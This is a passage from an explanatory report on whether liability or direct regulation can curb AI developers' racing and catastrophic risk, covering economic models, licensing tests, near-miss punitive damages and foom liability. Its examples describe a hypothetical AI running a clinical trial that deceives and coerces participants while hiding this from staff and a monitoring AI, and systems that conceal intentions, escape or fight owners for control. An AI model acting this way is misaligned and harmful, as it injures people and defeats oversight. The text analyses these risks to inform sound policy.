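The table as a whole is more favourable to liability than the 91 per cent figure, which seems to support the sceptics. If each developer had to bear the whole cost of the danger it creates for all three, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent, even if they kept competing. In the scenario with 25 per cent danger, the same change would close about four-fifths of the gap. A large enough charge for the danger each developer imposes on others would slow the race a great deal.

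It is hard to make the charge large enough. To get from the first row of the table to the second, a developer's loss from a catastrophe it causes would have to triple. In the hypothetical trillion-dollar disaster, liability adds only about 3 per cent to the loss. That would lower the required cut in danger from 8.3 per cent to about 8 per cent, and the race would hardly change. In Gan's catastrophe, where the developer loses everything, ordinary liability would add nothing. The company would have to be charged from money it had set aside beforehand, or for smaller accidents that fast development also makes more likely.

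Tan's winner-takes-all model includes a charge paid only by a company that deploys an unsafe AI. Suppose deploying an advanced AI costs $50 billion and there is a 90 per cent chance it is safe. Without the charge, each rival deploys once the prize is worth about $56 billion, however bad the shared disaster would be. With a charge of $100 billion, each waits until the prize is worth about $67 billion.

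A prize of $1 trillion is far above both figures, so a company chasing it would deploy either way. The charge would have to be twice what the disaster costs each rival to produce the right decision for the two together. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much for global ruin and thinks the charge would work best for severe accidents that society survives. Because nobody could collect after an extinction, Tan also wants companies to deposit the money before they deploy, and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

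Liability might also lead developers to do more safety research, but Gan's model suggests they would offset part of the benefit by racing faster. If all three developers spend 25 per cent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if they kept the same pace, but they raise their research share from 50 to 75 per cent because a safer takeoff makes speed less dangerous. With the same safety spending and a common rule on pace, the chance is 4 per cent. When Gan makes safety research a quarter more productive, the developers lose about a quarter of the gain by racing faster.

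The effect of liability also depends on how many developers the law reaches. Gan calculates that if one developer slows to the common-rule pace on its own, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same restraint achieves when it binds all three. Liability that slowed one developer but didn't reach the others, perhaps because they operated from another country, would have the same limited effect. It could even backfire, because rivals speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what they already own. A voluntary promise has the further problem that the developer making it gains by breaking it. The White House accord of September 2026 didn't ask for a promise on speed.

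More developers also mean a faster race. In Gan's main scenario, two developers put 11 per cent of their computing power into research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four or five go as fast as the model allows and face an 81 per cent chance. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which the whole industry has a fixed pool of resources and dividing it among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. A liability rule that drove one of three developers out of the market might therefore reduce the risk more by doing so than through the threat of damages. Compulsory insurance would be more likely than liability alone to drive a developer out, because it also puts pressure on judgment-proof companies.

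Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving artificial general intelligence. Tan's model has a similar range of outcomes. A larger expected loss won't by itself stop a developer in that position if it would lose as much when a rival deployed. Damages can slow it only because the company that caused the harm pays them and the one that waited does not.

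Some measures reduce the prize for being first. Tan suggests having the winner share its gains with the loser, and shows that an equal split removes the rush. In Gan's model, developers slow to the common-rule pace if they all publish their research findings immediately, because nobody can then get ahead. In Weil's example, by contrast, a developer that publishes its methods pushes the leaders into hasty releases. The results differ because Weil describes one company helping others catch up, while Gan assumes that everyone publishes everything at once, which real companies don't do.

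### Rivals that would stop together

Developers in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it, but real developers watch each other, and one that sees a rival pause might pause as well. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

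Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and model the problem behind it. Two firms develop a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. A firm with better technology earns more and takes business from the other, but every advance carries a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 2 per cent. If the month carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. If the risk is 3 per cent, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. If it stopped alone, it would lose business, and its rival's work could still cause a disaster.

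Liability might matter more here. Suppose the month carries a 1.5 per cent risk of disaster, and the firm carries on because it stands to gain 2 per cent. If liability raised the firm's loss from the disaster by half, the firm would treat the risk as 2.25 per cent and be willing to stop if its rival did. If liability raised the loss by only 3 per cent, as in the trillion-dollar disaster, the firm would still carry on. This extends Fudenberg and Koh's model, which doesn't include liability.

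Whether firms that are willing to stop actually do so depends on information and trust. The model predicts that when each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit. When the news travels slowly, both may race until the disaster happens, and they always do if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Damages don't give either firm this information or trust. Lawsuits do expose internal documents, but usually years too late to show a rival what a company is currently training.

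*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms race if the danger is low, and the leader waits for safety to catch up if it is high. In between, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Hidden progress makes waiting harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

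Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms lose only their own profits in a disaster. They add in a footnote that if firms took any of society's losses into account, restraint would be easier to sustain and there would be fewer situations in which both always race. Liability is one way to make firms take those losses into account. In the middle range, though, firms facing liability could hold back together but might still race because each expects the other to.

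Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether a bigger danger slows developers down. Tan assumes that a rival will deploy whether or not the first company waits, so waiting gains nothing, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond, so waiting can work. Their assumption probably fits companies that have worked openly on similar models for years better, while Tan's fits a final sprint for a prize that only one company can win. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the early part of the race but expects a rush at the end, when a company that has fallen behind sees its rival about to win. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) can't settle this disagreement because it varied only each player's private risk and kept the competition the same.

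### Who ends up paying

Another doubt about liability is that developers will simply raise their prices. Tsoy (2026) studies this in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, using an economic model in which one company provides an AI model and several competing businesses pay to use it. One example is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The economic model covers everyday failures like this one but not catastrophes.

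Suppose the agency pays the provider $10,000 a month and expects the chatbot's mistakes to cost it another $1,000. If a new law makes the provider pay for the mistakes instead, the provider's fee rises to $11,000 in Tsoy's model. Both companies earn as much and invest as much in safety as before. This happens when the law only moves an existing cost from one company to the other, because they renegotiate the fee to offset it.

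The result is different when the law creates a cost that neither company was bearing, such as damages for people who previously got nothing. Even if the two companies pass that cost on in the fee, they can still save money by preventing accidents. Tsoy finds that the new cost makes safety work more valuable but also makes the whole business less profitable, which leaves less reason to invest. Investment rises if safety work can prevent most of the accidents and falls if most of them would happen anyway.

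Liability for harm to strangers might improve everyday safety even if customers end up paying for it. It would probably work better if it covered every provider, because they could then all raise their prices to cover the cost, whereas a single liable provider that raised its fees would lose business to the others. Even then, a provider might invest too little in safety, because it alone pays for the work but has to share the benefit with its customers when they negotiate the fee.

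*Innovation, Tort Law, and Competition* (Baumann and Heine, 2013) examines firms that compete to introduce new products. Competition makes them launch too early, which makes severe product risks more likely than they should be. The paper concludes that this may justify punitive damages, since a firm that pays only for the harm it causes can still profit by hurrying.

Suppose launching a month early is worth $1 billion to the $300 billion developer and adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a $5 billion accident that would barely affect its reputation. If victims have a 30 per cent chance of making the developer pay, ordinary damages cost it $150 million on average, so it launches early. An award of about $33 billion, nearly seven times the harm, would cancel the gain, and the developer could pay it. In the race for the $400 billion prize, no award the developer could pay would be enough.

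## Liability or direct rules for harms that cannot be undone

When a developer could not pay damages large enough to slow it down, the obvious alternative is a rule that applies before anyone gets hurt. Economists have compared liability with such rules since the early 1980s, often for harms from drugs, toxic waste or polluting factories.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four tests for choosing between liability and direct rules: whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each tool costs to run. The first test favours liability when the company knows its own product best, because it will use that knowledge if it expects to pay for accidents. The next two favour rules when the company cannot pay or victims will never find it,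 because it then has little to fear from a court. Liability usually costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone.

The tests give different answers for two of the invented accidents from earlier and for human extinction.

| Test | Corrupted records ($100 million) | Escaped model's cyberattack ($20 billion) | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
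| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer knows the model, but governments may know more about the targets | Nobody knows much |
| Could the developer pay? | Yes | A $300 billion company could, but a startup could not | No |
| Would it face a lawsuit? | Often not | Probably | No |
| Which tool costs less to run? | Liability, though many claims are too small to pursue | Liability | The cost hardly matters |

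Liability suits the case of the corrupted records, except that many victims will never learn whose AI agent did the damage. A regulator could fix this by requiring developers to log what their agents do and notify the firms affected. It could leave the rest, including how careful developers should be, to the courts.

For the cyberattack, the choice between liability and direct rules depends on the company. The $300 billion developer can pay the damages, and victims with $20 billion at stake will hire investigators. A startup worth $1 billion might have a model that can do the same damage, but it could pay only a twentieth of the $20 billion before going bankrupt.

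Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the safety programme that is best for the company is not the best for the public. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. Safety programmes costing $10 million, $50 million and $200 million would cut that chance to 1, 0.5 and 0.1 per cent. Under strict liability the company can lose only its $5 billion, so the three programmes cost it $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, including expected losses, and it picks the first. Counting all the harm, the expected cost to society is about $2 billion with that programme and $400 million with the most expensive one.

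Under negligence, the company would spend $50 million on safety if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care. It would never spend $200 million, because it expects to lose only $100 million even with no safety programme. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence would give the company a significant incentive to choose either of these stronger programmes, but here that could be true only of the $50 million one. Only a direct rule would get the company to choose the programme that is best for society, and only if the regulator knew which programme that was.

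Liability fails the payment and lawsuit tests for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to pay damages. The cost of running a regulator barely matters, since an agency with a budget of $500 million a year would pay for itself by cutting the yearly chance of even a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.05 percentage points. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* suggests that lawsuits may control very unlikely events better than rules do, because rules are expensive to write and enforce, but that reasoning applies to rare accidents of ordinary size. The only remaining test that could favour liability is whether developers know more about the risks than regulators do, and much of the dispute over AI is about that question.

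### Why the two tools can work together

Shavell concludes that societies have mostly chosen sensibly, using lawsuits for everyday accidents and rules for serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), explains mathematically why using both often makes sense.

Suppose three developers have models that could each do $1 billion of harm, and a fourth has one that could do $29 billion. As before, each halving of the accident risk costs the same. A regulator that cannot tell the four apart has to hold them all to one standard, and the best one is set for the average harm, $8 billion. The first three developers then each pay for three more halvings than are worthwhile, and the fourth makes nearly two fewer than it should.

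If victims also have an even chance of making a developer pay, the dangerous developer expects an accident to cost it $14.5 billion, so it voluntarily exceeds the standard and ends up only one halving short. The regulator no longer needs the standard to restrain that developer and can relax it to the level that suits the other three.

This no longer works if the dangerous developer has only $2 billion. It then expects to lose at most $1 billion, so liability makes it take no more care than the relaxed standard requires. The regulator has to go back to the strict standard, and liability adds nothing. Shavell proves more generally that when companies have few enough assets or a small enough chance of being sued, rules alone do as well as rules and liability together. Liability alone is best only if companies are certain to pay in full, and between those extremes it is best to use both.

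Rules can also correct for companies underestimating a risk. In a variant of the model, each company knows its own circumstances, but only the regulator knows a fact that affects the danger for all of them. An AI regulator might be in that position if every developer had to report accidents to it, even if the regulator understood each model less well than its developer did.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give a different reason for using both liability and direct rules, which applies even to companies that can pay damages and are always sued. Under negligence, a company has to guess how much care a court will demand. If a company is already taking the ideal amount of care, spending another $1 million would prevent about $1 million of harm. But if the court is as likely to find the company careful as careless, the company counts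 only half of that benefit, because it pays for the harm only when it is found careless.

More care also improves the company's odds in court. If the extra $1 million cuts its chance of losing by one percentage point, that is worth another $400,000. The total benefit is $900,000, so the company won't spend the money and will take less care than is ideal. If its chance of losing falls by five points, the total benefit is $2.5 million and the company will take more care than is worthwhile.

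Taking a little more care changes a developer's odds of being held liable least when nobody knows what courts will demand. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's 1987 working paper uses genetic engineering as its example of such uncertainty and car accidents as its example of settled expectations. Courts have barely begun to say what care a frontier developer owes, so negligence liability alone probably produces too little care, and a legal minimum would help. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that regulators should set this minimum lower than they would if there were no liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) add a mild premise needed to complete the argument. The regulator should demand the full amount of care only where liability is absent, as with a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue.

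### What waiting is worth

Compensation can be inadequate even when the courts survive and the defendant is rich. *Safety and Health Regulation* describes a railway that sued to stop someone from removing the pillars that held up the ground beneath its trains. The court sided with the railway because damages could not set things right after people had died. Courts rarely order a halt to a risky activity, so prevention falls mostly to regulators. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* argues on economic grounds that when victims can recover only part of their loss, as with death or serious injury, negligence liability alone gives poor results, and the best policy may combine it with rules.

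In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied building projects that would permanently destroy a natural area. They showed that when a step is irreversible and better information is coming, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

Their point applies to a developer that wants to let anyone download its model, because it can never take the model back. Suppose the release would bring society $100 billion of benefits if the model is safe and do $600 billion of harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth $30 billion on average. If a year of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefits by $10 billion, waiting is worth $81 billion on average, because a dangerous model would not be released.

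If the developer instead kept the model on its own servers and could switch it off after $50 billion of harm, releasing it immediately would be worth $85 billion, and waiting would be a mistake. So the case for holding a model back depends heavily on whether the developer can undo the release.

A developer that received all the benefits and expected to pay for all the harm would make the same calculation and wait. But a company worth $300 billion can lose no more than that, so it values releasing the downloadable model at $60 billion. It would still prefer to wait if the year's delay cost it only $10 billion, but if rivals would take $40 billion of its gains in that year, waiting is worth only $54 billion and it releases the model. Liability does not affect this choice, because the company loses everything in the disaster anyway. A rule that held back every developer until the tests were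 finished would protect the option to wait, which no payment after the release can restore.

A rule like this faces two serious objections. First, waiting helps only if people learn something in the meantime. If the year of tests revealed nothing, the delay would reduce the value of the release from $30 billion to $21 billion. Second, delay can also do permanent harm, for example to patients who die before an AI system finds the drug that would have saved them. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a better reason for a wait tied to particular tests than for a pause of arbitrary length.

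### The 2024 exchange over liability and regulation

In 2024 Lawfare, a website about law and national security, published a debate over whether regulation or liability should come first. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued for regulation, with liability supporting it. They credited liability with adapting quickly, since a court can judge each accident on its facts before anyone updates a rulebook. They also thought companies would find it harder to influence dozens of courts than a single agency.

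They still thought liability could not be the main safeguard. Judges sometimes refuse to impose enormous damages they consider unfair, so even a company that could pay may not have to. Judges and juries may also struggle with the technical questions, and many of the experts who could help them have close ties to the developers. Strict liability could discourage valuable work, because a developer would pay for all the harm it caused while much of the benefit went to other people.

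Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued that liability should be the main way to govern AI, with other rules filling the gaps. In Weil's view, a tax on the risks that developers impose on others would work less well. Governments can tax carbon because each tonne adds a roughly known amount to climate change, even though nobody can trace a flood to a particular emitter. The risk of a given decision about AI is hard to measure beforehand, but people can often trace the harm afterwards.

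Weil's main argument is that regulators understand frontier models less well than the companies that train them, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. Where a rule is clearly worthwhile, a company facing liability would probably follow the same practice anyway. Rules also work best for established safety methods, and nobody yet has a method that would make an AI system reliably safe however capable it became. Weil thinks no set of rules could ensure safety, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Strict liability would at least give companies a reason to look for better methods.

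On innovation, Weil replied that if AI benefits outsiders, governments should subsidise those benefits rather than excuse developers from paying for harm. Legislatures could also settle the liability rules in advance instead of waiting years for courts to do it.

Weil thinks a jury setting punitive damages after a near miss would judge the danger better than a regulator could, since the jury would know how the system had failed. This is a good argument when an accident leaves evidence and a working court, but it does not help with the first permanent catastrophe, because there would be no jury afterwards. If nobody knows how to make a very capable system safe, the company's better knowledge of its own model isn't enough for it to decide whether to build one. A regulator could forbid such a system without knowing how to make it safe.

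Weil writes that liability works badly if small accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe, since there would be nothing to sue over in time. It could also fail if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents does little to prevent large ones. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem. The break-ins of 2026 give some support to Weil's view on the first, at least for hacking, because models did relatively minor damage to outside companies before anything worse happened. They are weak evidence about other dangers, such as biological weapons.

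Weil also admits that developers might move to countries with weaker courts, and that a treaty to enforce foreign judgments may not be feasible. Liability would be much less effective if a government took over AI development, but so would most regulation. Developers may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state however much they expect to pay in damages, so Weil accepts that some security rules, with government help, may be necessary. Weil says releasing models for anyone to download may also justify direct rules because of its effect on rivals.

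Both sides want liability and some direct rules, and both think current law falls short on catastrophes. They differ mainly on whether to rely on liability or direct rules when nobody understands the risk well.

### Research that liability discourages

In May 2024, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors put regulation first. But that September, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. The 2026 article notes that such capabilities are now emerging and calls direct regulation urgent, while still defending negligence as the best basis for lawsuits.

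Ramakrishnan's most important argument builds on a warning in the 2024 Lawfare article that fear of lawsuits may keep companies from investigating their models' dangers. A test that finds a danger is evidence that the model can cause that harm. It is also evidence that the company knew about the risk, which exposes the company to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same reason to avoid testing. But regulators also require makers of many other hazardous products to run tests, and American AI developers have had much weaker testing obligations.

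Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested strict liability as a possible remedy, since a court would not need to ask what the company knew. Ramakrishnan doubts that it would work. Evidence of misconduct would still raise the damages, and proof that the model caused the harm would cost the company more, because it could no longer defend itself by showing it had been careful. A developer might even prefer the more dangerous way to release a model, which is to let anyone download it. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the logs may show who used it for a cyberattack, but if anyone can download it, victims will find it much harder to prove that the attacker used that model.

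Lawsuits can also uncover facts, as the litigation after Three Mile Island began to do, so the overall effect on what the public learns is uncertain. But lawsuits mostly expose what a company already knows, and the worry here is about tests it never runs. Those missing tests are probably the bigger loss for risks as poorly understood as AI systems escaping human control, because outsiders depend heavily on developers to discover these dangers.

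Ramakrishnan also warns that after a disaster, a developer facing a ruinous judgment might race even faster, because a huge success could save the company and a second disaster would cost it little more. Legislatures could reduce this incentive by raising damages for companies that failed to investigate or disclose a harm, or by making executives personally liable if they had not hired independent auditors before a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks such changes deserve study but would probably not be enough.

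The article also challenges Weil's view that negligence cannot apply to the decision whether to build or release a risky system at all. Ramakrishnan cites a case in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. If so, negligence might delay some releases that Weil expects it not to affect, but only if the developer feared a verdict more than competition from its rivals.

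### Doubts about both tools

Dean Ball, who supplied the example of the $5 trillion cyberattack, distrusts both courts and regulators. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball warns that heavy liability could end the freedom that made the software industry so productive. Judges created much of modern product liability without a vote in any legislature, and Ball expects them to keep expanding liability beyond whatever limits a law sets. Ball also sees political problems with central regulators.

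For ordinary harms, Ball prefers contracts to liability. AI systems acting for the developer and its customer would negotiate how to share the risk, and in return the developer would be shielded from lawsuits. A florist might get generous cover and a hospital much less. This could work well between a developer and its customers, but a victim with no contract has no one to negotiate for them. Ball would let the contracts provide for outsiders and let lawmakers set minimum terms, but lawmakers would then have to decide what developers owe to strangers, which liability law already defines.

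Ball is sceptical of both liability and direct rules, but doesn't claim that contracts would deal with catastrophes. Ball argues that managers tend to put such extreme losses out of their minds, so liability gives them only a weak reason to prevent them. For those risks, Ball is open to collective insurance or to some direct rules, in the form of technical standards written narrowly for catastrophes.

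Ball also considers a bargain that protects developers from lawsuits if they follow a regulator's rules or the industry's best practices. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give an economic reason for such a bargain. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of an undeserved judgment can stop companies from doing useful things. They argue that if regulators gather information in advance and set a standard, compliance should sometimes end liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a full shield would remove the reason to go beyond the rules, and that AI safety methods are too immature to fix as a standard. For now, a reduced penalty looks like a better choice than a full shield.

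### What a licence would have to check

The duties that van der Merwe and colleagues suggest courts or legislatures could impose would also make a reasonable list for a licensing authority. It would check whether the developer had:

- tested the model for dangerous misuse and for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for
- built safeguards that work reasonably well against both
- protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from thieves
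- discussed these risks properly before deciding to train, store or release the model

A licence required only for public release would not cover models that escape during testing, so the authority would have to act before training or before the company used the model internally. Ramakrishnan would also give independent investigators the legal power to verify the developer's work. This would help with companies avoiding looking for dangers for fear of creating evidence, because a company that had not looked could not get a licence.

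All of this still requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that approval systems like the one for prescription drugs work only if regulators can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and that experts disagree too deeply about AI for regulators to do this. Liability can work without such agreement, because what the developer pays depends on the harm that actually happens.

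How much licensing helps depends on how well the authority's tests work. Suppose 100 developers each apply to license one model, and five of the models are dangerous. If the tests reject 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the safe ones, the authority stops four dangerous models and 19 safe ones. If the tests are no better than tossing a coin, it stops about half of each kind. Licensing then makes the world safer only by reducing the number of models, which a cap could do without tests.

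Stopping 19 safe models to catch four dangerous ones would be clearly unreasonable if a dangerous model would only corrupt some firms' records, but it might be well worth doing if one could kill everyone. In that case, even a crude cap on AI development could be defensible. A regulator with poor tests may therefore still be useful against permanent catastrophes, but it would have to defend its decisions as a limit on AI development, because it could not honestly claim to identify which models are safe.

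When nobody knows whether an AI system is safe, a licensing rule makes the developer wait until it can show that the system is safe, whereas liability lets the developer go ahead until someone gets hurt. Waiting is the better default for a step that cannot be reversed, provided the delay produces useful evidence. But if no developer could show that a highly capable system was safe, a strict licence would amount to a ban, and its supporters should acknowledge this.

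An authority could also make the opposite mistake and approve nearly everything, because it cannot judge the evidence or because the industry has too much influence over it. Weil points out that a company also has limited reason to keep improving safety after approval, though the authority could demand new tests and withdraw a licence. A shield from lawsuits would make a mistaken approval much worse, because the developer of a dangerous model would no longer risk having to pay even for the smaller harms that courts handle well.

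## Proposals to make liability reach catastrophic risk

Ordinary damages arrive too late for a catastrophe, and several lawyers and economists have tried to fix this by changing who pays or when.

| Proposal | Who pays | When | How much | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss punitive damages | A developer whose system caused a small accident | After the small accident | The harm done, plus the expected cost of the catastrophe it risked | Nobody can collect after a catastrophe |
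| Foom liability | The same developer | After the small accident | A multiple of the harm that grows with the number of warning signs | The same, without a jury estimating the risk |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer pays premiums and the insurer pays victims | Before training or release | A premium for cover up to a fixed limit | Leaders underestimate the risk or cannot pay for it |
| Shared residual liability | The rivals of a developer that has run out of money | After the catastrophe | Whatever the failed developer could not pay | One company is too small to pay |
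| Protection from suits in return for oversight | The developer pays for audits, and victims lose some claims | Before any harm | The cost of meeting a private body's standards | Courts act late and unpredictably |

All of these proposals need a rule about who is liable, and American law has not settled on one. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents show whether the company that built a model or the customer that used it must pay for harm the model causes.

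### Near-miss damages

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into joining and hides this from the staff and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would make the developer pay that sum as punitive damages, so each participant would get $20 million on top of the $100,000.

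This award is 200 times the harm, and current law makes it hard to get. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award large multiples of the harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice or recklessness requirement. The limit on multiples will be harder to change because it comes partly from the Constitution.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for one victim's share:

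**punitive award = N × (C ÷ T) × (E ÷ A)**

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages for, $2 billion in the example. C is the victim's own loss, and T is the total payable harm the developer should have expected. E measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the risk of the injury also halves the catastrophic risk, E is 1; if it cuts the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent, E is 0.2. A is the average of E over all the injuries, so the largest awards go to victims for whom precautions against the injury would most reduce the catastrophic risk.

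Because T is an expected value, it depends on how likely the trial was to go wrong in this way. Suppose the chance was one in ten. T is then $1 million, and the total award rises to $20 billion. The developer pays that one time in ten, so on average it pays $2 billion, which matches the size of the risk. But Weil also suggests that courts could set T by measuring the harm the system actually did. They would then award $2 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

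Near-miss damages could make the racing developer wait, but only if the possible disaster is large enough. The developer gains $20 billion by moving a month early and expects to lose an extra $2.7 billion by doing so, even without any lawsuit. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the month's extra percentage point of risk adds $10 billion in expected harm. Charging the developer for all of it raises the cost of hurrying to $12.7 billion, so the developer still hurries. It waits once the harm passes about $1.73 trillion. Harms of that size are conceivable. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

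This works only if the company can pay the award. Suppose the disaster would do $2 trillion of harm, and the developer runs a 5 per cent risk of causing it if it waits and 6 per cent if it hurries. If its system is certain to cause a near miss first, the award is $100 billion or $120 billion, and the extra $20 billion is enough to make it wait. If only one such system in three causes a near miss, the awards have to triple to $300 billion and $360 billion to have the same effect. A company worth $300 billion would lose everything either way, so it would have no reason to wait, which is the judgment-proof problem again. A company worth $3 trillion could pay either award, so it would still have a reason to wait.

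The jury would also have to notice the extra percentage point of risk that hurrying adds. If it estimates the risk at 5 per cent whether or not the developer hurried, the award penalises the developer for the release but not for hurrying it.

#### Can a court estimate the risk?

Weil wants safety researchers to help estimate the risk by testing models. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could follow it, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying a 4 per cent chance of the first by a 5 per cent chance of the second gives the 0.2 per cent in the clinical trial. The total across all tested routes is only a minimum, because the tests will miss some routes. An error in either estimate changes the award in proportion. If the second figure were really 0.5 per cent, the developer should owe $200 million instead of $2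 billion.

Jurors are supposed to judge what the developer knew, or should have known, when it released the system, which is difficult after an accident. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi argued that juries set punitive damages badly, largely because an event looks more likely in hindsight than it did beforehand. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes their case for changing the law. Weil told AXRP that juries can be quite inaccurate as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, since developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. Hindsight bias, if strong, is a consistent error that would make awards too high. Awards that are too high are probably a smaller worry for safety than awards that are too low, but they would also discourage some useful systems.

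#### Preventing the near miss without preventing the catastrophe

A developer could respond by eliminating the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. The formula partly prevents this. If the developer protects 90 of the 100 participants but leaves the 0.2 per cent risk unchanged, the other ten split the same $2 billion in punitive damages and get $200 million each. The developer saves only the $9 million in ordinary damages.

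But if the developer protects all 100, nobody can sue and it saves the whole $2 billion. The formula therefore gives a developer a very large incentive to stop the last visible accident, whether by making the system safer or by making its failures harder to see. Quiet settlements would have a similar effect.

Some dangerous systems might never cause a near miss. The system in the clinical trial revealed its intentions over something small, and Weil points out that it could have done far more harm by concealing them until it had a better opportunity. Developers would therefore pay near-miss damages much more reliably for clumsy systems like this one than for patient ones. This gap is serious because people who fear a loss of control worry most about patient systems.

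### Foom liability

"Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody can stop it. In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson, who is less worried about this than many, looks for a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. The scenario needs many separate things to go wrong, so Hanson expects many more accidents in which only some of them do. An AI might try to hide its plans and fail, for example, or seize control of itself but lack the abilities to do much damage. Hanson would hold the owner strictly liable for those accidents, require insurance, and set the damages like this:

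**damages = (M + H) × F^N**

H is the harm to the victims, and N is how many of eight conditions contributed to it. The conditions are that the AI was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had an owner who negligently failed to monitor it, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control, or stole other people's property. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum that makes even a nearly harmless accident expensive, and F, the factor by which each condition multiplies the amount owed.

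Suppose M is $10 million and F is 5. The clinical trial involved an agent and deception, and a jury might also find negligent monitoring. Those three conditions would give damages of $2.5 billion, close to Weil's $2 billion. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the known loss was tiny, so nearly all of the damages would come from M. If a jury counted agency, a wide range of tasks and theft, OpenAI would owe about $1.25 billion. If the jury also decided that taking almost a week to notice was negligent, the total would be $6.25 billion. With all eight conditions, a $10 million accident would cost $7.8 trillion, which no company could pay.

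A jury applying Hanson's formula counts features of the accident instead of estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Counting is easier, but it gives theft the same weight as self-improvement. Someone also has to choose F beforehand, so people would still argue about risk, but at an earlier stage. If F were 2 instead of 5, the clinical trial would cost $160 million. Hanson accepts that people would keep arguing about these numbers, and hopes they could at least agree on the form of the policy.

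The two proposals also send the money to different people. Weil would give the whole award to the victims, so they and their lawyers have a strong reason to sue. But someone who stands to receive $20 million for a $100,000 injury has little reason to avoid it. Hanson would pay most of the award to a much wider group, but victims who are compensated only for their losses may not bother with a long lawsuit, and then the developer pays nothing.

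Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in the foom scenario, said the policy might help if countries enforced it worldwide. Worldwide enforcement would be hard to achieve, and near-miss damages would need it too.

### Compulsory insurance

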